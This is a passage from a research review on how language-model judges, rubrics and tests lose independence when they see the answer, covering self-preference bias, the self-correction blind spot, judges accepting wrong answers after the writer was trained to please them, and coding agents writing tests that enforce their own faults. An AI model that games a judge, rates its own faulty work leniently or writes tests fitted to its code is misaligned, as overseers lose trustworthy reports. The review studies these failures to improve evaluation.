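| Revised with four pairs from a strong model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
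| Revised with four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the wins, so the benchmark scores are better evidence than the wins. They rose too, which suggests that the revisions captured something experts value. Revision alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because one round with a strong model's answers improved the scores, while one round with a weaker model's answers brought no improvement on either benchmark.

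The revised rubrics were still poor at telling good answers apart. On pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen model, the question-only rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40% of the time, and the best revised rubrics 49%. The researchers counted ties as errors, so scores below 50% don't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing.

Training also makes the candidate depend on the rubric, because the model learns to produce whatever earns points, including things that don't improve the answer. In longer training runs with rubrics written from the question alone, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly. With rubrics revised using varied strong answers, the decline came much later.

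This method can't find a fault that all the answers share. If every strong model's answer lacks a warning against mixing bleach and vinegar, comparing the answers won't show that it's missing. A reader with relevant knowledge could still notice such an omission, as the dietitians did, so the choice of reader matters even when the candidate answer is hidden.

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea more broadly in *PReMISE*. They learn one reusable set of criteria from pairs of answers that people have compared, then test how often it gives high scores to answers that exploit weaknesses in the rubric. Refining the criteria lowered that rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, so criteria learned from many answers can still produce false passes.

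### Whether gains on a blind rubric carry over

A blind rubric is useful only if meeting its criteria makes an answer better. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested this in October 2026 on 105 questions from HealthBench. Three models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Anthropic's Opus-5) wrote rubrics from the questions alone. GPT-5.6-Terra answered the questions, then edited each answer as little as possible so that it would meet every criterion in a generated rubric. The researchers scored the original and edited answers on the expert rubric and calculated

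$$Q=\frac{\text{expert criteria met after the edit}-\text{expert criteria met before}}{\text{expert criteria not met before}}$$

If an answer fails nine expert criteria and the edit brings a net gain of one, $Q$ is 1/9, or 11%. Opus-5's rubrics achieved roughly that result and were the only ones to produce a statistically significant gain. Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics produced no gain. An answer could therefore pass every check in a blind rubric and come hardly any closer to meeting the experts' criteria.

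Edits that made answers worse on the generated rubrics carried over to the expert criteria much more than edits that made them better. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail every generated criterion, the answers also failed between 55% and 70% of the expert criteria they had previously met. The generated rubrics could therefore help detect a serious drop in quality, even though they were poor targets for improvement. However, making an answer fail every criterion takes a drastic edit, so the rubrics might not detect a much smaller change, such as one missing warning.

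Edits that addressed one criterion at a time help explain the difference. For 82% to 87% of the generated criteria that the original answers failed, editing the answer to meet the criterion didn't change its score on the expert rubric. For the criteria that the answers already met, editing the answer to fail the criterion left the score unchanged in 47% to 57% of cases. The models and the experts agreed more about what the answers already contained than about what they lacked. Perhaps the models that wrote the rubrics overlooked the same things as the model that wrote the answers, though another expert might also not have chosen some of the expert criteria.

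These results seem to conflict with *Chasing the Tail*, where training on question-only rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 0.172 to 0.300. The difference may arise because an untrained small model has many basic faults that a simple rubric can correct, whereas GPT-5.6-Terra presumably no longer had most of them. Training the small model on strong answers, without any rubric, also raised its score to 0.300.

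Skalnes and colleagues didn't include rubrics written after reading the answer. Their study shows that rubrics written without seeing it can be weak, but not whether seeing it makes them better or worse. No published experiment appears to have compared how many errors the two kinds catch. Konstantinou and colleagues' result for software suggests that seeing the answer first would make rubrics worse, but rubrics may differ from tests, because a model may be more likely to criticize an answer when writing a rubric than to question code when writing tests.

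A direct comparison would need answers with known faults and a corrected version of each. The same model would write one rubric from the question alone, one from the question and the faulty answer, and one from the question and other models' answers. A separate judge would then apply all three, since a model may favor its own answers whatever the rubric says. A rubric would count as catching a fault if the judge using it scored the corrected answer higher than the faulty one. The faults should include omissions as well as false statements, because a rubric writer who reads the shower answer can see everything it recommends but has to think of the missing warning.

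## Judges and reviewers who read the answer before forming their own view

Someone still has to apply a rubric or decide whether a program is fit to use, and a language model that does this sees the answer before it reaches a verdict. A reviewer of the shop's faulty program can hardly avoid reading it. But the rest of the reviewer's context can vary, and so can whether it works anything out for itself before reading the program.

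Discussions of biased reviewers often lump together four influences. In the shop example, a different comparison would isolate each one.

| Influence on the reviewer | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| The answer itself | Working out the charge for an order of 50 before or after reading the program |
| The reasoning behind the answer | Reading the program with or without the programmer's argument for "more than 50" |
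| The label "this is your own work" | Reading the same program as the reviewer's own or as another model's |
| A liking for its own style | Reading the same fault in the reviewer's style or in another, with no label |

### The answer itself

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, comes closest to isolating the effect of the answer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered grade-school math problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, so only about 20% of its answers were right. The same model then judged the answers without an answer key and accepted 65% of the wrong ones. Zhou next trained the model to produce answers that its judge would accept. After this training, the judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers, while the share of right answers stayed at about 20%.

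The judge could have done much better, since it solved 93% of these problems on its own. Zhou therefore had it solve each problem without seeing the candidate answer, then accept the candidate only if the two answers matched. The last column below is the likelihood ratio of a pass, calculated from Zhou's figures.

| How the judge reached its verdict | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
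|---|---|---|---|
| Read the answer, before training | 65% | 96% | 1.5 |
| Read the answer, after training | 91% | 97% | 1.1 |
| Solved the problem without seeing the answer | 1% | 97% | 80 or more |

Hiding the candidate may not be necessary if the judge has to commit to its own answer first. On a smaller sample, Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the candidate if in doubt, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, with the candidate still visible, it accepted 1.2%.

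However, the two instructions differ in more than their order. A judge told to recompute still decides whether to accept the answer, whereas a judge that commits to its own answer first accepts only an exact match. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing a judgment with a comparison. In a repeat of the experiment with answers from another model, the judge that solved the problem first also had more room to think, with a limit of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) compared with 256 for the judge that read the answer.

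A judge that works independently and requires an exact match can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If $s$ is its accuracy on the problems that the candidate got wrong, then

$$P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})\le 1-s$$

With $s=0.93$ the limit is 7%, so a judge that passes 72% can't be working independently. The earlier limit on how far exposure can move a score, rearranged, gives the least information that must have leaked from the candidate into the judge's "own" answer:

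$$I\ge 2\,(0.72-0.07)^2\approx 0.84\ \text{nats}$$

This calculation assumes that the judge did recompute the answer and compare. It may simply have skipped the work and approved whatever looked plausible.

Changing the judge helped much less than changing the procedure. A larger model from the same family still accepted 77% of the wrong answers after training. A panel of judges from three model families accepted 55%, even though all three had to agree.

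### The reasoning behind the answer

A reviewer in the same session as the author also has the instructions, drafts and reasoning in its context. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a fresh context would help. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces in Korean (ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each, 150 in total. The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

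Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors that the review found, and F1 combines the two.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Single self-review | The whole session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh context with the request | The work and the original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
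| Second self-review | The whole session and the earlier review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Fresh-context review clearly beat only the second review in the same session. The first version of the paper also reported an advantage over a single self-review, but the records didn't support that when Song re-examined them.

One reason is that the original statistical test used only the first of the three runs, in which fresh-context review did unusually well, scoring 37.2% against 25.7% for a single self-review. In the second run, the single self-review scored higher, 28.6% to 25.0%.

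The other reason is a problem with the third run, in which the self-review scored only 19.4%. Song found that 92% of the descriptions of the review's findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song excluded the run because it was no longer possible to confirm that the descriptions were the model's unedited output. Without this run, the advantage of fresh-context review over a single self-review could easily be due to chance ($p=0.26$), whereas including it would make the advantage statistically significant ($p=0.043$). The records of the other runs also lack the model's raw output, so those runs are unverified too.

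A language difference complicates even the result that held up. The same-session reviewers wrote in Korean and the fresh ones in English, while the program that matched findings to errors used Korean descriptions. Song doesn't know which group this favored.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the conditions change the instructions, drafts and reasoning together. The errors were planted afterwards, so the session presumably contained no argument for them. A real programmer might argue in the notes that "more than 50" is correct, and this might persuade the reviewer. A cleaner test would give two fresh reviewers the same answer with a natural mistake, and show only one of them the reasoning that led to it.

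A reviewer with a fresh context can also have too little information. Song's fresh reviewers saw the work but not the request, so they could not have found the shop's fault. Reviewers who also had the request did no better in this experiment, perhaps because many of the planted errors were visible without it. One such error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days. When only the specification reveals a fault, a reviewer needs to see the specification but doesn't need the session.

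### Work presented as the model's own

A system can tell a model that the model wrote a text, or it can put the text where the model's earlier reply would be. Most chat models receive a conversation as turns marked as the user's or the model's, so a researcher can move the text between user and model turns without changing its wording.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this with errors. One version of a problem had the user propose a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1. In the other, the same wrong answer stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model carried on from there. Tsui measured the *self-correction blind spot*:

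$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%. These models didn't lack the knowledge to correct the errors, since they could correct the same ones when a user made them.

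Tsui traces the blind spot to training data, in which polished answers rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. The blind spot was small or negative in models trained to reason at length.

The 64.5% figure is for planted errors. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes came from a user, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share they could have caught, since a model that misses a mistake both in its own answer and in a user's message might still have the knowledge needed to catch it.

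Nobody asked these models for a review, and finishing their own reply is a different task from answering a user. The blind spot is therefore better evidence of how an error can survive in a session than of how a reviewer in that session would perform.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models fix bugs in real software projects and rate the correctness of each fix. The model gave its rating in the same reply as the fix, in its next reply, or in a fresh context where the fix appeared in the user's message. The projects' tests showed which fixes worked.

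When GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a fresh context, it rated a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen failed one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it gave the rating in the reply after the fix and 89% when it gave it in the same reply, mainly because it rated its failed fixes too generously. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes with no such loss, even when the conversation presented them as its own earlier work. Where a fix appears in the conversation therefore seems to matter most when the model rating it also wrote it.

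The bias also seems to occur when a model can't see the reasoning behind its work. It appeared in models that reason at length, even though the conversation no longer contained that reasoning when they gave their ratings. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 think for longer about the security risks of code didn't consistently reduce the bias. The reasoning models in Tsui's tests did much better, but the errors they faced were in problems with a definite answer, where a second calculation can expose a mistake. A risk rating leaves more room for a model to judge what it has done too leniently.

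Khullar and colleagues found that merely telling a model who had written the code made little difference, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the label alone changed scores. Ten models each chose 20 story ideas from a list of 200, then scored one another's choices from 1 to 7. The models wrote no stories, so they had no style to recognize. Who had actually made the selection didn't matter, but judges gave the same set 0.43 points more when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed the set to "another language model".

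The two findings differ less than they appear to. A difference of 0.43 is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of stated authorship weak because the ratings were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale, which is about 5%. Judgments of stories are also more open to suggestion than judgments of a program's security. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by only 0.2 points out of 10 and slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

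A label that names a real model can bias a judge through the model's reputation as well as through authorship. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, put true and false names on texts by commercial models. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text, and even when Gemini was the judge. With false names, the rate at which judges preferred a text changed by up to 50 percentage points. A reviewer that doesn't know who wrote the work can't be biased by authorship or reputation.

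### Self-preference without a label

A judge may favor its own text even when nothing identifies the author. According to Chae and colleagues, earlier researchers proposed that judges recognize their own writing, or that they favor text they find predictable, as their own usually is.

The story experiment tests for self-preference with the writing taken out. Without any label, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but the selections that scored highest with their own makers also tended to score well with the other judges. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for this and for how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average preference was 0.003 points. Yet the models did have distinct tastes, since a simple classifier identified which of the ten had made a selection 51% of the time. Sharing the maker's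 taste was therefore not enough to produce self-preference. This fits the idea that style causes it elsewhere, but the experiment had no condition that included style for comparison.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference even when judges applied objective criteria. They took the criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met:

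$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{share wrongly passed in the judge's own answers}}{\text{share wrongly passed in unrelated models' answers}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The researchers had 12 models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, without running them. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but about 1 for several others. GPT-5's ratio was so high partly because GPT-5 rarely said that other models' failing programs would pass. On simple instructions such as "use no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two significantly so.

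GPT-5 may favor its own faulty programs because, as a judge, it repeats the misunderstanding that caused the fault, rather than because of a preference for its own style. Pombal and colleagues controlled for how hard each program was for judges in general, which reduced GPT-5's ratio but left it far above 1 for most programs. This control doesn't rule out mistakes peculiar to one model. They also found that self-preference was associated with a judge's ability to recognize its own answers, and less with how predictable those answers were to it.

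On HealthBench, whose criteria leave more to judgment, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of other models did, after adjustment for its general strictness. The Llama and Claude judges were no more lenient on criteria their own answers had failed than on criteria that unrelated models' answers had failed.

Jhen-Ke Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found that judges showed no preference for their own answers when they had the official scoring standard. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded all the answers. Each model's average marks for its own answers and for the other's differed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

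For 12 of the questions, Lin then removed the detailed criteria from the standard but kept the official answer, which had no measurable effect on how well the judges agreed. When Lin also removed the official answer, agreement fell sharply and scores rose by 7 percentage points. Without an answer key, a judge has to work out its own answer, so its misunderstandings can again affect the grading.

This suggests one way to reconcile the studies. Pombal and colleagues' judges also had precise criteria, but a judge has to trace a program without running it to decide whether it passes a test, and it can repeat a mistake it made when writing the program. A judge comparing a short exam answer with a key has much less to work out.

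The studies also used different measures. Lin compared average marks, and the exam answers earned about 87% of the marks. Suppose a judge wrongly restores 10% of the marks another model lost but 15% of the marks it lost itself. Pombal and colleagues would count that ratio of 1.5 as clear self-preference, but it raises the judge's own average by only 0.65 percentage points more than the other model's (5% of the 13% lost). Lin could easily have missed a bias of that size.

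Lin doesn't report how the judges treated their own answers once they no longer had the key, so the study doesn't show that the key removed a preference for those answers. The judges may never have had one. A third of the questions had no official answer.

### Answering first, reading second

If a judge errs because it adopts the candidate's answer instead of forming its own, it can answer the question before reading the candidate's answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced this as *reference-guided* judging in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They had noticed that GPT-4 could solve a math problem by itself but still be misled by someone else's wrong solution when grading. They therefore had the model answer the question separately first, then put its answer in the judge's prompt as a reference.

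*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to a model checking its own draft. The model writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers them, and revises the draft. In the *factored* version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft, so it can't copy the draft.

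In the factored version, the candidate can still suggest what to ask. The shop's program can prompt a question about an order of 50, but someone who has only the shop's rule answers it. The version that Konstantinou and colleagues used for software tests left the faulty code in view, so it did not have this protection. Some forensic laboratories reveal information in stages for a similar reason.

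Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested judges that use their own answers as references. Eleven models graded answers by three weaker models. With ordinary step-by-step judging, all eleven marked too many answers correct, by between 11 and 22 percentage points on average. On most tasks, whether a judge could answer a question had little to do with whether it graded other answers to that question correctly. Giving the judge its own answer as a reference made the connection much stronger.

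Relying on its own answer helps a judge only if that answer is usually right. A judge with a wrong reference may fail a correct candidate merely because the two disagree. On MMLU Pro, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions, judges graded better with their own answers as references only if they answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between tasks.

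The limit on independent judges shows why accuracy matters so much. If a judge is right with probability $s$ on every problem and accepts only exact matches, it passes right answers with probability $s$ and wrong ones with probability at most $1-s$. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore at least

$$\frac{s}{1-s}$$

In the worst case, the judge makes the candidate's mistake every time it is wrong. A judge that is right 93% of the time is then about 13 times as likely to pass a correct answer as a wrong one. If the judge is right only half the time, it is equally likely to pass either, so a pass gives no information about whether the answer is correct.

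Zhou's judge did far better than the minimum, but it had an unusual advantage. It could solve 93% of the problems, while the same model got only 20% right when it wrote the candidates with its reasoning suppressed. In ordinary use, the writer and the judge may be equally capable, and the writer will then tend to make mistakes on problems that are also hard for the judge. The limit depends on the judge's accuracy on those problems, which could be much lower than its overall accuracy.

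Zhou also tried the method on programming problems, where it made a weak judge worse. A model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge selected one it thought would work. Zhou measured the gap between the judge's approval rate and the lower share of selected programs that passed hidden tests. When an 8-billion-parameter judge had to write its own solution first, this gap fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 59 to 64.

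Programs and essays are also harder to compare with a reference than numbers are, because two good answers can look different. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that reference answers raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 69% to 74%. They then had another model rewrite the worse answers to exploit the reference, for instance by copying its format or wording. On these pairs, the reference slightly lowered the judge's accuracy. Judges also marked down valid solutions that took a different approach from the reference, much as the narrow tests in SWE-bench reject working repairs.

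The judges didn't write those references, but a judge's own answer could have the same effect. A judge could avoid this by committing only to what any good answer must contain, such as the warning against mixing cleaning products in the shower example. Zhou suggests extending the method to open-ended work this way, by having the judge commit to a rubric or a test it can run, but hasn't tried it.

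## Whether writing the test first is enough

Programmers already have a practice that seems to settle the check before the code exists. In *test-driven development* (TDD), a programmer writes a test for a small piece of behavior that doesn't exist yet, runs it and watches it fail. The programmer then writes just enough code to pass the test, refactors the code (tidies it without changing what it does), and starts again. Programmers call this cycle "red, green, refactor" because testing tools show failures in red and passes in green. Advocates recommend cycles of about five minutes.

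Watching a test fail before writing the code shows that the test can fail, but not that its expected result is right. Suppose a shop has always charged 5 for shipping, and a programmer is about to add free shipping on orders of 50 or more. A test that expects 0 on an order of 50 fails at first, as it should. A test that expects 5 passes before the programmer has changed anything, so the programmer can tell that something is wrong with it. But a test that expects 3 also fails at first, even though 3 is wrong. And if the shop had no shipping program yet, every test would fail at first, including the one that expects 5.

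Only some of the benefits claimed for TDD concern fitted tests. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, covers the main ones. Writing the test first makes it easier to state the result the programmer wants instead of restating what the code does, and the red step guards against tests that can't fail. The other benefits concern design and pace. Programmers have to think about how others will use the code before they write it, they build only what a test requires, and they can tell which small change caused a failure. For these reasons, TDD could improve programs in a trial even if the tests were no more independent of the code.

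### Trials with programmers

Estimates of how much TDD helps human programmers vary widely across published studies. Rafique and Misic (2013), in *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*, combined 27 studies and found a small improvement in program quality and little or no effect on productivity. Industrial studies showed a larger gain in quality and a larger loss of productivity than academic ones. In the academic studies, the quality gain was also larger when the TDD group put much more effort into testing than the comparison group, so some of the gain may come from testing more rather than testing first.

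Many of these studies compared TDD with a "waterfall" process, in which programmers write the whole system before testing it. TDD differs from waterfall in both the order of the work and the size of the steps, so a fairer comparison is iterative test-last development, where programmers also work in small steps but write each test just after the code it covers.

In *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the effects of the different parts of test-driven development (TDD). They recorded 39 professional developers from two companies working on tasks such as a bowling scorekeeper, using either TDD or iterative test-last development. Software logged each edit and test run, which gave 82 usable records, each of one person doing one task. For each record, the researchers measured how long the development cycles were, how much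 their length varied, what share began with a test and what share were spent refactoring. The researchers scored the programs with their own acceptance tests.

Test order had so little to do with program quality that the researchers dropped it from their statistical model. Shorter cycles were associated with better programs. A typical cycle of 8 minutes, the average, was associated with a quality score about 14 points out of 100 higher than a typical cycle of about 50 minutes, the longest observed. However, the model explained only 12% of the variation in quality, and the developers often didn't follow the researchers' instructions. About three-quarters of the assignments called for test-driven development (TDD), but on average only a third of a developer's cycles began with a test. The requirements were also complete and fixed from the start, so the study could not have detected any help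 that TDD gives in working out an unclear requirement.

Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020), in *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*, assigned the method instead of only observing it. They ran 12 experiments at eight universities and four companies, with 411 participants who were new to both TDD and iterative test-last development and had just taken a short course. Participants had two and a half hours for each task, and the researchers scored each program by the percentage of their hidden tests it passed. TDD programs scored about 7 points lower on average (95% confidence interval from 14.5 points lower to 0.3 points higher), so the difference was not quite statistically significant. Results in single experiments ranged from 29 points lower to 17 points higher. People who have practiced TDD for years might do better than these beginners.

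These trials give little reason to think that test order by itself improves programs, but they provide almost no evidence on whether it makes tests more independent. Both Fucci and Santos scored the participants' programs and ignored their tests. Suppose a programmer working test-first misread the shop's rule and wrote a test that expects 5 on an order of 50. The program would lose points on the hidden tests, but it would get the same score if the programmer had written a good test and ignored it. Researchers would have to run each participant's tests on a correct program and count the tests that enforce a fault to measure independence. Santos and colleagues published the code of the participants who consented, so somebody could try this if the code includes the tests.

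People who test software also tend to look for confirmation that it works. In *A Controlled Experiment on Time Pressure and Confirmation Bias in Functional Software Testing* (Salman, Turhan and Vegas, 2019), 42 graduate students designed tests from a written specification. They wrote significantly more tests that confirmed behavior the specification described than tests of situations it didn't mention, and time pressure made no detectable difference. Writing tests earlier probably wouldn't prevent this, because the tendency affects how people read the specification as well as the code. For example, someone reading the shop's rule thinks of orders of 20 and 80 before thinking of a negative total.

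### Coding agents that write tests first

Willison, in *Red/green TDD*, a chapter of his guide to working with coding agents, recommends writing tests first for different reasons. Agents may write code that doesn't work or that nobody needs, and he thinks writing the tests first protects against both. It also leaves behind a test suite that can catch later mistakes. He insists on the red step, which is checking that the tests fail before writing the code, because a test that already passes doesn't exercise the new code. The practice is also easy to request, since good models can follow "use red/green TDD" without further explanation. The guide reports no measurements.

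Some measurements support him. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), three models produced more correct solutions to programming-contest problems when asked to write tests before the program than when prompted to think first in four other ways. The tests may have helped mainly as a form of planning.

*TDAD* (2026) found that telling smaller models to follow test-driven development made them break more existing behavior. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, fixed 31 of 100 bugs with or without the instructions, but the share of existing tests that failed after its changes rose from 6.1% to 9.9% with them. When the model was also told which tests a change might affect, the share fell to 1.8%, so it may have needed facts about the project more than a procedure.

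The Thoughtworks article reports a small trial from 2026 that looked at the tests as well as the programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built three pieces of business software of different sizes, with or without TDD instructions. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then ranked the results without being told how Sonnet had made them. Each of the five batches had two TDD solutions and two non-TDD solutions. One batch also had two solutions for which the agent wrote tests first but didn't work in small steps. The three batches for the medium task reused the same two non-TDD solutions, so the trial had only six different non-TDD solutions.

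| Task | Mutation score without TDD | Mutation score with TDD | Tokens used with TDD, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90%, 92% | 93%, 94% | 8.5 times |
| Medium | 84%, 90% | 77%, 81%, 81%, 90% | 3.0 times |
| Larger | 87%, 89% | 85%, 86% | 4.9 times |

The mutation score, which is the share of mutants that the tests catch, hardly differed between the methods. The article gives no scores for the second medium batch. The token counts overstate the extra cost because they include text that the model reread cheaply from a cache.

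Opus usually ranked the non-TDD solutions higher. They took first and second place in two of the five batches, and first and last in the batch for the larger task. A TDD solution came first only once. Its instructions had been changed to put more emphasis on design, and the other solution from the same instructions came last.

The reused solutions also show that the judge was inconsistent. In the first medium batch, Opus ranked the solution with 75 tests above the one with 107. In the next two batches it reversed that order, and in one of them it reported a fault it had not mentioned the first time. Opus made up a new rubric as it went along, which may explain the reversal. Because the order of two unchanged programs can flip, small differences in rank between TDD and non-TDD solutions mean very little.

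Mutation scores are more stable, but they can't detect a fitted test. The tool makes its mutants from the agent's own program. If that program gives free shipping only on orders of *more than* 50, one obvious mutant changes the condition to "50 or more", which makes the program correct. The test that expects a charge of 5 on an order of exactly 50 fails on this mutant, so it is credited with catching a fault. A suite full of tests that enforce faults could therefore have an excellent mutation score.

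One TDD solution did contain such a test. The task was to turn raw records into a report. The program added a count of employees to a total in dollars, and the agent had written a test that required this wrong total. Opus reported the same or a similar fault in three of the other nine solutions to the task, including one made without TDD, where no test covered it. That suggests the agents tended to misread this part of the task, or that the description was unclear. The agent may have made the mistake before writing the test or the code, in which case writing the test first could not have helped.

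Some TDD sessions also produced tests that used the program's own code to compute the expected answer. Such a test would pass whatever the program did, so it is hard to see how writing it first would help.

### Whether an agent's own tests change the outcome

The timing of an agent's tests matters only if the tests affect its work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,000 attempts to fix the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the bugs and fixed 71.8%, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% and fixed 74.4%.

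Models differ in many ways besides their testing, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four of them. They asked two models to write new tests and told the other two not to.

| Model | Instruction | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
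| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the changes in bugs fixed was statistically significant, but the results don't rule out a modest benefit from testing. Both models told not to write tests fixed fewer bugs, and for Kimi K2 the true loss could be as large as 6 percentage points. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests.

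Many of these files barely tested the program against a written expectation. For all five models that wrote enough of them to study, commands that printed a value outnumbered assertions, usually by at least three to one. An agent that prints the charge for an order of 50 and sees 5 has to judge whether 5 is right with its program in context and no written expected value to compare it with.

A stronger effect appears when the expected results come from somewhere else. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps revising a program until it passes a given set of tests. The system fixed 94.3% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with human-written tests, but 68.0% with tests it wrote itself. The first figure overstates the system's ability, because the same tests were used to guide it and to score it. It is more useful to compare the bugs for which the system wrote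 its own tests. It fixed 93.3% of those where all of its tests failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix. Bugs that are easy to test may also be easy to fix, which would explain part of that figure. Still, the system worked test-first in every case, and its success varied greatly with the quality of the tests.

### Order and isolation

Konstantinou and colleagues found that blind tests caught more faults than tests written after the code, and they call the blind condition a "test-driven workflow". Their result seems to conflict with the lack of a clear benefit from TDD. Part of the conflict disappears because most of the TDD trials scored programs, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues counted the faults that tests detected.

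The rest may come from treating *order* and *isolation* as the same thing. Order is whether the tests or the program came first. Isolation is whether the test's writer could see the program or the work that led to it. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the models wrote the blind tests after the faulty programs already existed, but those tests did better because the models wrote them in a fresh context.

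TDD within a single session puts the test before the code but doesn't isolate the test from the agent's plan for the code. Seeing that plan counts as exposure, even though no code exists yet. An agent that has read the shop's rule as "over 50" and planned its program accordingly can still write a test that expects a charge of 5. In the Thoughtworks trial, Opus examined the session records and found that the agents told only to write tests first had always designed the whole program, including its edge cases, before writing any test.

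Working in small steps avoids some of that planning but exposes the agent to its own code, because only the first test in a TDD session is written before any code. Suppose the agent first tests an order of 80 and writes the condition "more than 50" to make the test pass. That line is in context when the agent writes its next test, for an order of exactly 50. If the second test expects 5, it will pass immediately, and an agent that takes the red step seriously should stop and ask why. The agents in the trial sometimes skipped that step or wrote code ahead of the tests.

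Assigning the tests to a separate agent doesn't guarantee isolation either. Liang and colleagues point out that agents with different roles may still share a context, a model or a mistaken specification.

This explanation fits the results, but nobody appears to have tested it directly. An experiment would have to vary order and isolation separately:

| | Writer of the tests has only the specification | Writer of the tests has the whole session |
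|---|---|---|
| Tests before the program | A fresh context writes the tests, then another writes the program | An agent plans the program, writes the tests, then writes the program |
| Tests after the program | One context writes the program, then a fresh one writes the tests | An agent writes the program, then the tests |

If the programmer never sees the tests, the two cells on the left should produce equally good ones, since the writer has the same information in both. The top-right cell is the informative one. If its tests were as good as the blind ones, writing them first would be enough. If they were as poor as those in the cell below, the plan would be doing as much damage as the finished code.

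The comparison needs the same faults in every condition, which is hard to arrange when the tests are written first. Researchers could collect faulty programs in advance, along with the plan that led to each, and put only the plan in the context before asking for tests. They could then run those tests on the faulty program and a corrected one. Another group of agents should write tests in the main session before any planning, to find out whether the session makes the tests worse even when it contains only the request. Models that reason at length might plan the program anyway, so researchers would have to check the reasoning for signs of planning.

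Nobody should be able to edit the tests after seeing the program, because that would again favor tests that the program passes. The researchers should count both the faults caught and the tests that fail on the correct program, because tests written without seeing the program might catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. A second round could let the programmers see the tests, to measure whether having them first leads to a better program, which is what TDD's advocates mostly care about.

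## Fixing the criteria before seeing the candidates

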